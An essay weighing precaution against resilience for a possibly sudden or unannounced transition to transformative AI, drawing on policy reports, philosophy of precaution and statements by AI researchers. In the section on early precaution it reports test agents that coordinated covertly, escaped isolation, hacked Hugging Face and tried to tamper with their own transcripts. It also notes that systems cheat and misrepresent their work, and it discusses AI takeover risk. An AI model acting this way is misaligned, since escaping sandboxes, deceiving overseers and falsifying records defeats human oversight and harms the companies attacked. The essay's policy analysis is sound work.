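# Precaution and foresight when the transition to transformative AI could be sudden

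## What a sudden and unannounced transition would be, and the choice it poses

Transformative AI is AI that would affect society on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. A sudden transition to it would happen faster than people can normally change laws, institutions and defences. An unannounced transition would be under way inside AI companies before governments or the public knew of it. Nobody has shown that either has begun. Engineers, governments and researchers have to decide how much the mere possibility should change what they build, enact and study now, while the evidence is incomplete.

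### Transformative AI and the intelligence explosion

The term "transformative AI" began as shorthand for setting grant priorities at the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it for AI that would bring on a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition is based on AI's effects, while two older terms are defined by its abilities. A superintelligence, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's sense, greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) could perform any intellectual task that a person can. AI could be transformative without meeting either definition. A system that could only read papers, propose hypotheses and design experiments would qualify if it sped up science enough. So would systems that could do the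 work behind most full-time jobs at roughly the cost of human labor.

The drawback of defining transformative AI by its effects is vagueness. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares the definitions then in use, says it is far from obvious what a change on the scale of the industrial revolution would consist of. That criticism is fair. In practice, people can also apply such a label only once the effects are visible, so no regulator could use it as a trigger.

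The idea of an intelligence explosion dates from the mid-1960s, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpassed every human being at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the phrase its current meaning: an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Under this definition, AI systems would only have to do AI research and development well enough to speed it up dramatically, a less demanding condition than Good's. Chan and colleagues worry mostly about software, because a developer can use an improved system for the next round of research almost at once, whereas better chips take years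 of manufacturing and construction.

AI could be transformative without an intelligence explosion, for example by remaking the economy steadily over forty years. And an explosion inside a few companies would not necessarily transform the rest of the world as quickly. Chan and colleagues grant that slow experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation might hold back new technology even if AI systems were superhuman in every domain.

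### Sudden, unannounced, or both

How sudden a transition is depends on how fast the technology changes relative to the institutions around it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. An intelligence explosion would widen that gap enormously, while faster legislation would narrow it.

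Whether a transition is unannounced depends on who knows about it. Developers use their own AI systems, including unreleased ones, for their own work, which is called internal deployment. Bengio and colleagues note that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Chan and colleagues add that companies first use the systems relevant to automating research internally, so a good deal of automation could happen without anyone outside seeing it. Ordinary commercial confidentiality would be enough to keep it hidden, even if no one intended secrecy.

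A transition can be sudden without being unannounced, or the reverse, though people often conflate the two. Suppose a developer publishes full monthly figures on its automated research, and within ten months its AI goes from a useful assistant to a better researcher than the company's own scientists. A statute that takes three years to pass would come too late, even though everyone knew what was happening. Now suppose another developer hands its research over to AI gradually over six years and tells no one until the end of the fifth. Legislators would have had plenty of time to pass the same statute if they had known when to start.

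A line of arithmetic shows how the two combine. Let H be the time from the start of a transition to the first serious harm. Let D be the delay before outsiders learn of the transition, E the time they then need to gather convincing evidence, and L the time it takes to put a response in place. Waiting for evidence works only if

D + E + L < H.

In the first example, H is ten months and L is three years, so waiting fails even if outsiders know everything on the first day. In the second, H is at least six years, but the five years of silence use up most of it. The two cases therefore need different remedies. A duty to report on internal deployment shortens D but doesn't lengthen H, so a government could have excellent information about a sudden transition and still have too little time to act on it.

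History gives some reason to doubt that H will be so short. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, reviews writing, the printing press, industrialisation, nuclear weapons and the internet, and concludes that societies eventually absorbed each of them into new norms and institutions. Makrehchi also proposes a test: AI belongs with these earlier revolutions if labour markets, education and law adapt within years, and probably does not if events overwhelm them within months. But most of these cases unfolded over decades or centuries, so they are poor evidence about how institutions would cope with a change that took months, and Makrehchi allows for extreme risks that break the pattern.

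As of early October 2026, AI does much of the research at the companies developing it, but nobody has established that an intelligence explosion has started. Chan and colleagues reported in September that research staff at the leading companies delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems, and that some delegate all their coding. By Anthropic's count, AI wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code by May. Chan and colleagues judge that the resulting productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an explosion, but that the newest systems are likely approaching that level. This judgement warrants caution, partly because the group includes employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies supply the automation figures and choose which to publish. The systems also still disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. There is no agreed test for an intelligence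 explosion, and Chan and colleagues say that defining one precisely is a task for future research.

### Foresight and precaution

Foresight is organised work on possible futures that aims to improve present decisions. It includes forecasting, which uses past and present data to predict events, often with probabilities, and scenario planning, in which people write coherent accounts of several possible futures and ask how their plans would fare in each. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has developed four scenarios for AI in 2030, which Bengio and colleagues reproduce. They range from a stall in progress to systems that match or surpass people at cognitive work, and the OECD's analysts consider all four plausible. If so, a minister who plans only for a stall is taking a risk. But knowing that the fastest case is plausible is not enough to decide how much to spend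 on insuring against it.

Precautionary design is one way to prepare for a sudden transition. It means building systems, rules and institutions with safety margins, ways to reverse decisions and safe ways to fail, to guard against harms that no one has yet demonstrated. Structural engineers have worked this way for centuries, designing beams to carry several times the expected load without claiming that such a load will ever come. An example of reversibility in AI is offering a model through an online service, which lets the developer restrict or withdraw it later. Once a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can recall them.

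The precautionary principle is a family of principles about when precautionary measures are justified. It came into English from German environmental policy of the 1970s, and its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the Earth Summit in 1992. They agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

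This is a weak form of the principle. It removes one excuse for inaction, but a government may still weigh costs, and the people who want the measure generally still have to make the case for it. Strong forms shift the burden of proof. A 1998 meeting of environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, declared that the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, should bear that burden. On the strictest reading, an activity may not proceed until its proponent has shown that it is safe. Intermediate rules include keeping activities well below the level at which anyone has observed harm, or requiring the best available safety technology.

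A weak form of the precautionary principle would let a legislature require companies to report how far they have automated their research, even without proof that an intelligence explosion is coming. A strong form would require a company to show that handing its research to AI is safe before doing so. Critics of strong forms argue that nobody can prove a new activity harmless, so the rule, applied consistently, would forbid nearly everything.

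Both ways of placing the burden have already appeared in AI policy. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes frameworks that companies and governments are developing. Some trigger specific safety measures when new evidence of risk appears, while others require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. But a developer might use a system for its own research for months before releasing it, or never release it. An unannounced transition would take place during this internal use, which a check at release would not cover.

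### Two dilemmas about timing

David Collingridge described the difficulty of choosing when to act on a technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), before modern AI. The problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, is that people can steer a technology most easily when they know least about what it will do. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) reproduces his own formulation, which begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." He continued that by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

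The second half of the dilemma has a social mechanism. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that as a technology spreads, people and institutions adjust their behaviour around it, and groups form with an interest in its continuing. When experience reveals which controls would be desirable, those groups obstruct them. Collingridge's remedy was to favour decisions that people can easily correct once they turn out to be wrong, which makes him an early advocate of something close to precautionary design. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, revisit his work for what it can contribute to current debates on responsible and accountable innovation.

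In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues call a version of this choice the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures by acting too early, or leave society exposed by waiting for conclusive evidence.

The evidence dilemma clearly resembles Collingridge's, but it puts more weight on the fact that rules, like technologies, become hard to change. Bengio and colleagues give the example of some current regimes that decide which models need stricter risk management by how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since found ways to make a model more capable by using more computing power when it runs, which a training threshold does not count. A threshold that was reasonable when it was written may therefore already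 measure the wrong thing.

Both dilemmas assume a period in which knowledge about a technology grows while control over it declines. During that period there might be a tolerable time to act, when regulators know enough and can still change the technology. A sudden transition would shorten the period, perhaps to nothing, because the decisive evidence and the loss of control would arrive almost together. If the transition were also unannounced, knowledge would accumulate inside the companies, and the technology would become hard to change while regulators knew no more than they did at the start.

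Suddenness makes waiting more dangerous, but it also makes early mistakes more likely, so it does not quite settle the matter in favour of acting early. The faster AI changes, the more likely it is that a detailed rule written this year will fit next year's systems badly. Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare in advance, since progress during an explosion would outpace normal policymaking, but they want governments to activate those preparations as evidence about benefits and risks comes in.

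### Three positions

People who take this predicament seriously have responded in three main ways. Advocates of precaution in advance would put some restraints and safeguards in place now, before anyone has demonstrated the harm. In terms of the sum above, their response would not wait for D or E. They accept a definite burden today to guard against a loss that may never come.

Advocates of resilience doubt that anyone can aim such restraints well. They would help societies withstand, adapt to and recover from harm, whatever its source, and would reserve binding restrictions for harms that have already appeared. Stronger hospitals and better-defended computer networks are useful whether or not AI progress accelerates. The position is weakest if the first serious harm could be one that societies can't recover from.

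The remaining position relies on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure if a stated capability or risk appears. Bengio and colleagues record that several AI developers have already written such commitments into their safety frameworks. These commitments are attractive because the slow part, agreeing on what to do, happens beforehand, so L shrinks to the time it takes to carry out a plan. But they work only if somebody notices that the threshold has been crossed and is in a position to say so.

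Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether there would be warning, and whether it would reach anyone outside the developers. Someone who expects years of clear public signals has little reason to accept restraints today, while someone who expects none will have little trust in restraints that begin only at a set threshold. People disagree about how much a society would lose by restraining a technology that would have been safe, how much it would lose by failing to restrain a dangerous one, and which of these errors it could later undo. They also disagree about whether writing and rehearsing scenarios improves decisions under this kind of uncertainty or mainly makes participants feel prepared.

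## The case for precaution before the evidence is complete

People who favour early precaution argue that governments and developers should put some restraint in place before the evidence is complete, and they give three reasons. A sudden transition to transformative AI could do irreversible harm. Conclusive evidence of the danger may arrive only with the harm itself. And the measures that would prevent the harm, such as laws, inspectorates and secure data centres, take longer to build than the transition may last.

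The evidence that AI could do irreversible harm comes from incidents that did little damage. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents on hacking tasks, each supposedly cut off from the others. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own behaviour. Paul Christiano helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he calls the harms from such events so far "very small-scale" but thinks that much more powerful systems might do irreversible ones. His concern is an extrapolation, since nobody has yet seen an AI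 system do large and permanent damage.

The claim that proof can come too late has more historical support. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point to the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986. The successful flights were real evidence, and they helped lead engineers to neglect warnings about the tenth.

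Other parts of a response besides legislation are also slow. In an example from Chan and colleagues, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one patient at a time.

The conclusion follows from these premises only if one also assumes that the restraint would work and would not create a danger as grave as the one it guards against. The best-known objection to strong precaution is directed at this assumption.

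### Gardiner's principle and the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to work out when precaution of this kind is reasonable in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). His starting point is the maximin rule: compare the worst outcome of each option, and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In symbols, let u(a, s) be the value of taking option a when the world turns out to be in state s. The rule is to choose the option a for which

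min over s of u(a, s)

is largest. Probabilities do not enter into it.

As a general rule for living, maximin is absurd. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and a much better one in Chicago. Taking the better job means flying, and the plane might crash, so maximin favours the dull job. Gardiner's answer is to confine the rule to decisions that meet three conditions, which he takes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971):

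- The people deciding do not know the probabilities of the outcomes, or have good reason to distrust the estimates they have.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have possible outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Harsanyi's traveller could die in a crash, but knows that crashes are very rare and cares a lot about getting the better job. The example therefore does not count against the restricted rule.

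Gardiner also requires that the threat be realistic. A 2002 argument by another philosopher, Neil Manson, shows why this is necessary. A rule to prevent any activity that might lead to catastrophe, however remote the possibility, would contradict itself, because the preventive measure could always lead to catastrophe too. Such a rule would recommend strict limits on emissions, but it would also forbid them because they might conceivably bring on a depression and then a war. Gardiner avoids this by excluding possibilities with no credible support, though he gives no precise test of credibility.

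Some philosophers doubt that precaution has a core of this sort. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches our intuitions about the standard cases, and describes several precautionary practices from navigation that it claims match them better. On this view, nobody can rank such practices as weaker or stronger versions of one principle. That seems right about the AI proposals below, which range from filing reports to isolating computers. But a government considering a costly restraint still needs to know when fear of the worst case justifies it, and Gardiner's conditions are a serious attempt to answer that.

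### How well a sudden AI transition fits the conditions

Ignorance of the probabilities is the easiest condition to establish. Christiano, in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, says there is no quantitative model of an AI takeover and no set of comparable past events from which to estimate its probability. The sceptics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton researchers quoted by Casper and colleagues, reject any attempt to estimate the probability of AGI risk because there are no past data to calibrate it. They conclude that policymakers should not act on speculative estimates. Under Gardiner's principle, the same ignorance is a reason to guard against the worst case, if the other conditions hold.

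Christiano nonetheless estimates that the chance of a takeover would be something like 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. Anyone who trusts that figure doesn't need maximin, because ordinary expected-value reasoning would already justify a great deal of precaution. Someone who takes the figure less literally can still give bad outcomes extra weight. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk avoidance is a better basis for the precautionary principle than aversion to unknown probabilities, and it allows for versions of the principle that give the worst case more attention than other outcomes, but not all of it.

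The condition about gains is much harder to meet. Maximin is reasonable when the people deciding can do without the potential gains, and here those gains are enormous if the technology's advocates are right. One advocate, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A permanent ban would forgo all of these gains, so Gardiner's principle gives it little support. The principle gives more support to a delay of a year or two, which would postpone most of the gains rather than forgo them, but patients who died during the delay would never benefit. The condition therefore holds at best approximately, and only for temporary restraint.

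Whether the alternatives are unacceptable depends on what one takes the threat to be. Christiano defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people are as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be against the US military. Few people would accept that in exchange for earlier medicines. But the cautious option must also have a tolerable worst case. Suppose that racing ahead is worth 100 if the technology proves benign and −1,000 if it proves dangerous, while slowing down is worth 80 if it proves benign and 50 if it proves dangerous. Maximin favours slowing down. Now suppose that only one company slows down. If the technology is dangerous, the result is −1,000 whatever that company does, so maximin gives it no reason to slow down. Gardiner's principle therefore supports a restraint only if it binds everyone who could cause the harm.

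The remaining question is whether the threat is realistic. Chan and colleagues set out a mechanism for an intelligence explosion and judge it consistent with the existing evidence, which they call preliminary. A coherent mechanism with some data behind it is much more than one of Manson's bare possibilities. The claim that very fast progress would lead to a permanent loss of human control has less support. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines. This is an informed guess, and taking over the internet would still fall short of taking over the world. The threat of serious harm seems realistic by any reasonable standard, but the case for the most extreme outcomes depends more on the judgement of people close to the technology.

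### Regulating in order to get the evidence

The least demanding case for precaution concerns rules that would produce evidence. Casper and colleagues wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* against a growing group of politicians, investors and academics who wanted strong evidence of harm before any far-reaching regulation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had given the need for empirical evidence as one reason for vetoing a safety bill. Casper and colleagues accept the value of evidence but argue that the available evidence is biased, so waiting for it favours some conclusions over others.

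One source of bias is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI system for browsing the web, which sometimes turned aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, although researchers could have learned a good deal from one. Some harms are also harder to measure. When developers train a language model not to make openly prejudiced statements, the subtler associations that remain are much harder to detect. The industry also funds much of the research, which Casper and colleagues compare with the tobacco industry's long campaign to delay regulation by demanding more proof. People can abuse a demand for evidence, as the tobacco industry did, but the comparison cannot show that any particular demand is insincere.

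Casper and colleagues base their remedy on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their AI systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what may go into food. Process regulation governs how developers carry out and document their work, as nutrition label rules do for food producers. Casper and colleagues concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because such rules impose little burden and produce the missing information. If a rule on registering advanced systems uses a crude threshold, the likely harm is unnecessary paperwork for some companies.

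Casper and colleagues list 15 policy objectives, most of them about documentation. Developers would register their most advanced systems with a government body, whether or not they meant to release them, and would report on risks, security measures, computing power, shutdown procedures and incidents. The law would protect whistleblowers, and courts could compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. Requiring documentation matters partly because companies have an incentive not to record dangers that a hostile lawyer might later find. When Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, Britain, Canada and the United States had fully achieved only one of the 15 objectives, creating a national AI institute. None of the seven allowed courts to compare competitors' safety documents.

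This is a good argument for a modest conclusion. The concession about substantive regulation puts Casper and colleagues closer to their opponents than either side's rhetoric suggests, since many of those opponents also object mainly to far-reaching measures. Like any reporting duty, the 15 objectives would help more against an unannounced transition than against a sudden one. Casper has since gone further, telling Shapira in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* that he supports a policy of pausing AI. He is relatively unworried about rogue superintelligence and mainly fears that a handful of companies will hold extreme power, so a person can favour strong restraint without expecting an AI takeover.

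### Preparing to slow down

Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to restrain AI development as well as observe it. They start with observation. They say that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover AI systems that companies use for their own research, or fail to specify what companies must report. They want companies to send governments and auditors standard figures on the share of research that AI performs, the pace of progress, and how companies divide spending among human researchers, experiments and AI labour. Independent evaluators might also examine a system before its developer uses it internally, or work inside the company, as bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors do.

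The programme's second priority is pacing and constraint. A government could make further automation of research conditional on adequate safety measures, or limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. It could also prepare with data centre operators to pause specific research workloads, and require developers to run some evaluations on isolated networks. Chan and colleagues also want tools for verifying international agreements, since no country will slow down if it suspects that others are cheating. The third priority is to prepare society for harms that these restraints fail to prevent, through emergency plans, medical countermeasures and legal limits on governments' own use of AI.

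They warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except a favourite, and that delay has its own downsides. This warning deserves more than the single paragraph they give it. One of their main fears is that an intelligence explosion would erode the checks between companies, states and branches of government. An office with the authority to halt AI research anywhere in the country could do the same if the wrong person controlled it.

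*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) makes a narrower request, asking the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of automated AI research. At one count, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed the statement. Their reason, which fits the arithmetic above, is that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They do not ask anyone to slow down now. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea.

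That restraint partly explains the breadth of support. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam signed while admitting that he did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. The statement is good evidence that many insiders take rapid acceleration seriously, but weak evidence that they would support any particular measure to slow it.

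### Slowing down now

Amodei went further in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models because AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer, and because the Hugging Face incident showed what a badly behaved swarm of agents might do. He uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and having outside evaluators confirm it, rather than halting training. Anthropic committed to giving such evaluators access similar to that of employees. Amodei's other two steps, coordination among companies in democracies and then among governments worldwide, depend on others.

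Amodei also answers an old objection that he once held himself, that researchers would have little use for the extra time. In 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause, models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so there was little to study. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can investigate. Amodei believes that even one or two extra years of such research could greatly reduce the risk. He gives a good reason for thinking that extra time would be more useful now than in 2023, but he doesn't estimate how much a year of research would improve safety, and nobody else has a reliable estimate.

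Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to who is calling for a slowdown. He agrees that an unregulated race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that preserved the companies' relative positions would suit the leader. This is a reason for someone other than the companies to set the pace, and Amodei partly accepts it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation with risk assessments, audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI would build its successors without people. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

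Christiano's Hinton Lectures contain the most direct argument for acting at once. He thinks the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security, governance and risk management to slow down more sharply later. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes at length his reasoning about what would happen if developers waited. Christiano expects that developers would become unable to control the systems they were producing at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion. If they then tried to hold a powerful system back, there is a good chance that someone would steal it or that the techniques behind it would leak. The people responsible for assessing risk might not notice in time that anything was wrong.

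A plan to slow down only when danger appears depends on several things that do not yet exist. For example, a company needs good security to keep a dangerous system locked up, and good security takes time to build. Society therefore has reason to be cautious before danger appears, though waiting would otherwise be reasonable. The argument is less convincing on how much slowing is necessary, since companies could in principle improve their security without slowing their research at all. Christiano evidently doubts that they would do so quickly enough. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he gave the lectures in a personal capacity. His view that a takeover is possible within a year is at the alarmed end of informed opinion.

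### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance, because there are risks on every side. If nobody may take a step that could cause serious harm until someone has proved it safe, then regulating an activity is as suspect as the activity itself, and so is doing nothing. For example, a regulator who keeps a new medicine off the market until the tests are complete protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease, so the principle forbids both approving the medicine and withholding it.

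Sunstein also argues that people think the principle helps them because they look at only some of the risks. Vivid recent events come to mind easily, and a loss feels worse than missing out on a gain of the same size. Someone who has just read about escaped AI agents sees AI as the risk and regulation as the protection, and does not ask what could go wrong with the regulation.

Slowing AI development could also cause harm in several ways. It would delay treatments, and a government might use its new powers against its opponents' companies. If only democracies slowed down, an authoritarian state might build the most powerful systems first, which Amodei regards as a grave danger in itself. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he combines pacing with restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China and stronger protection against the theft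 of models. A rule that AI research must stop until somebody proves it safe would, by the same standard, require proof that stopping is safe, and nobody could prove either.

In the same book, Sunstein defends an "anti-catastrophe principle" for grave risks to which nobody can assign probabilities, provided that governments consider the costs of avoiding them. This is close to Gardiner's view, so the two disagree less about sudden AI transitions than their reputations as critic and defender of precaution suggest.

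### Steel's reply, and what remains of the objection

Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) contains the most developed reply. Steel points out that a usable version of the principle must specify how much evidence of a threat is enough, how bad the harm must be, and what to do about it. He also requires the response to be proportionate to the threat, which he judges by two tests. Consistency means that a version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means preferring less costly precautions among those that pass the consistency test.

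Steel's main example is climate policy. Suppose we use a version of the precautionary principle that requires a scientifically plausible mechanism leading to catastrophe. Continued heavy greenhouse gas emissions meet that condition. Steel finds no such mechanism for a sensible policy of cutting emissions, even though the policy has costs. The principle therefore recommends the cuts without also forbidding them, so it avoids the paralysis Sunstein describes.

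A similar version of the precautionary principle for AI might apply only where there is a plausible mechanism, with some evidence behind it, for irreversible global harm. It would not rule out a duty to report on automated research, since there is no credible way for reporting to cause a global disaster. The same is true of better security and the isolation of dangerous tests. These measures are also among the cheapest available, so it is efficient to start with them.

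Stronger restraints are harder to justify when their own risks are judged by the same standard of evidence. If the Hugging Face incident and a coherent theory are enough evidence to take a possible AI takeover seriously, an advocate of restraint cannot demand much more evidence for the possibility of a permanent tyranny equipped with superior AI. Governments have abused emergency powers many times, whereas no AI system has ever taken over a country. A permanent halt by one democracy that cannot verify what others do would probably fail this test, as would an unchecked power to shut down any laboratory. A temporary international slowdown, with verification and legal limits on whoever enforces it, has a much better chance of passing.

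Sunstein's objection therefore still defeats any argument from the mere possibility that AI will be catastrophic, and any demand that only the people who want to proceed prove their course is safe. Anyone who proposes a slowdown has to examine its worst case by the same standard they apply to racing ahead. For Christiano, that worst case includes theft, because poor security would let thieves take AI systems during a slowdown now or later. His case for slowing now depends partly on today's systems being less dangerous if stolen.

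## The case for resilience and for acting on demonstrated harm

People who favour resilience would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict AI over harms not yet demonstrated. The argument is older than modern AI, and its classic statement is the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988), which deals with chemicals, nuclear power and the courts.

### Anticipation and resilience

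Wildavsky compared two ways of dealing with danger. In anticipation, a central authority predicts harms and tries to prevent them, for instance by banning a suspect drug. Resilience is the capacity to cope with harms that nobody predicted, such as a drug industry's ability to develop treatments for new diseases. Money spent on anticipation is largely wasted if the prediction is wrong, while wealth, knowledge and spare capacity stay useful whatever happens.

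According to Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky preferred anticipation where people can predict a change and also know what to do about it. Where they have only one of these kinds of knowledge, he wanted more resilience and less anticipation, because a badly aimed precaution can itself do harm and uses up resources that would have saved lives elsewhere. Both kinds of knowledge are lacking for a sudden AI transition. Forecasts of it differ enormously, and nobody has an established method for controlling AI systems much more capable than today's. Wildavsky's rule therefore clearly favors resilience in this case.

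Short thought that Wildavsky took the idea too far. Wildavsky had reasoned that since society keeps getting safer even as new hazards arrive, new technologies must bring more safety than danger. Short replied that much of the improvement came from governments monitoring public health, which is a form of anticipation. He also objected that the people harmed by a trial-and-error policy are often not the people who made the error. Wildavsky's inference also relies on a historical record that contains only harms societies survived, and that record is poor evidence about harms they could not survive.

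Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had described this exception a decade earlier in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, which considered a society so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. They wrote that such a society would need to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. Martin Katzman, reviewing *Searching for Safety* sympathetically for the Cato Journal, thought that good risk management needs both anticipation and resilience. So the founding text of this position does not rule out precaution against irreversible harm, and the position's modern followers have to show that AI is not that sort of case, or that precaution would fail anyway.

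The philosopher Max More later turned a similar outlook into a rule, the proactionary principle. It places a high value on the freedom to innovate and requires anyone who proposes a restriction to count the benefits that would be lost. It also puts the burden of proof on those who want the restriction, which is almost the reverse of the Wingspread declaration. This burden is awkward in an unannounced transition, because the companies would hold most of the evidence and outsiders would have to argue for restrictions without it.

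### Why AI might leave time to adapt

The fullest version of the argument as applied to AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so a normal technology can still be transformative, but they expect the transformation to take decades.

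"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of AI methods from the development of products, and both from the slow change in how people and organisations work. Its main example is electricity, which barely showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The large gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines. Safety concerns also slow adoption. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, which relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

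Narayanan and Kapoor think that both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from its deployment, so they hold that their conclusion would be true even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast. This is their most important claim about a sudden transition, and the Hugging Face incident is evidence against it. The incident happened during a test, before any customer had adopted the agents for that work, so some harms can evidently occur before adoption. It is not evidence about how fast factories or hospitals will change.

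They do not expect experts to settle their differences soon, and they distrust probability estimates too much to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They want governments instead to prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out false. They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. For example, governments could pay for research into how criminals actually use AI, about which people know strikingly little, and collect reports of failures systematically instead of relying on the news. They would also judge each proposed policy partly by the evidence it produces. Publishing a model's weights makes research on it easier, while keeping them private makes it easier to monitor how people use the model.

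Most of the resilience measures on their list should be uncontroversial, such as technical expertise in government, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to adopt AI. Their list also includes promoting competition and the open release of models. They argue that when many products depend on one model, a single flaw exposes all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through machines running Microsoft Windows. Wildavsky had made the related point that backup systems protect a society only if they do not all fail together.

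Narayanan and Kapoor concede that open release could make a superintelligence harder to control, but they recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. That is reasonable advice for funding or the number of regulators, which a government can change later, but it does not work for published weights because nobody can recall them. Their own test favours policies that do little harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong, and by that test openly releasing the most capable models is one of the weaker policies on their list.

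### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026, in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their view of the economy but thought that AI was dangerous enough to justify extraordinary action by governments. They replied with an account of what makes an intervention extraordinary:

- It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harms that people expect but nobody has demonstrated.
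- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal processes of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

A measure that has more of these features needs a stronger justification. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that precaution is sometimes warranted, and they rate American controls on chip exports as modest on this scale and evaluation of models before release as fairly low. They mainly oppose nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands through measures such as licences and bans on open weights. Nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly, but it was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they think rival states can match the leading systems within months. A government serious about nonproliferation would therefore have to keep extending its controls.

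Advocates of this approach cite encryption as a warning. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software because it would help criminals communicate out of reach of the police. Officials also proposed compulsory backdoors that would have let them read private messages, and they opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his own encryption software. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

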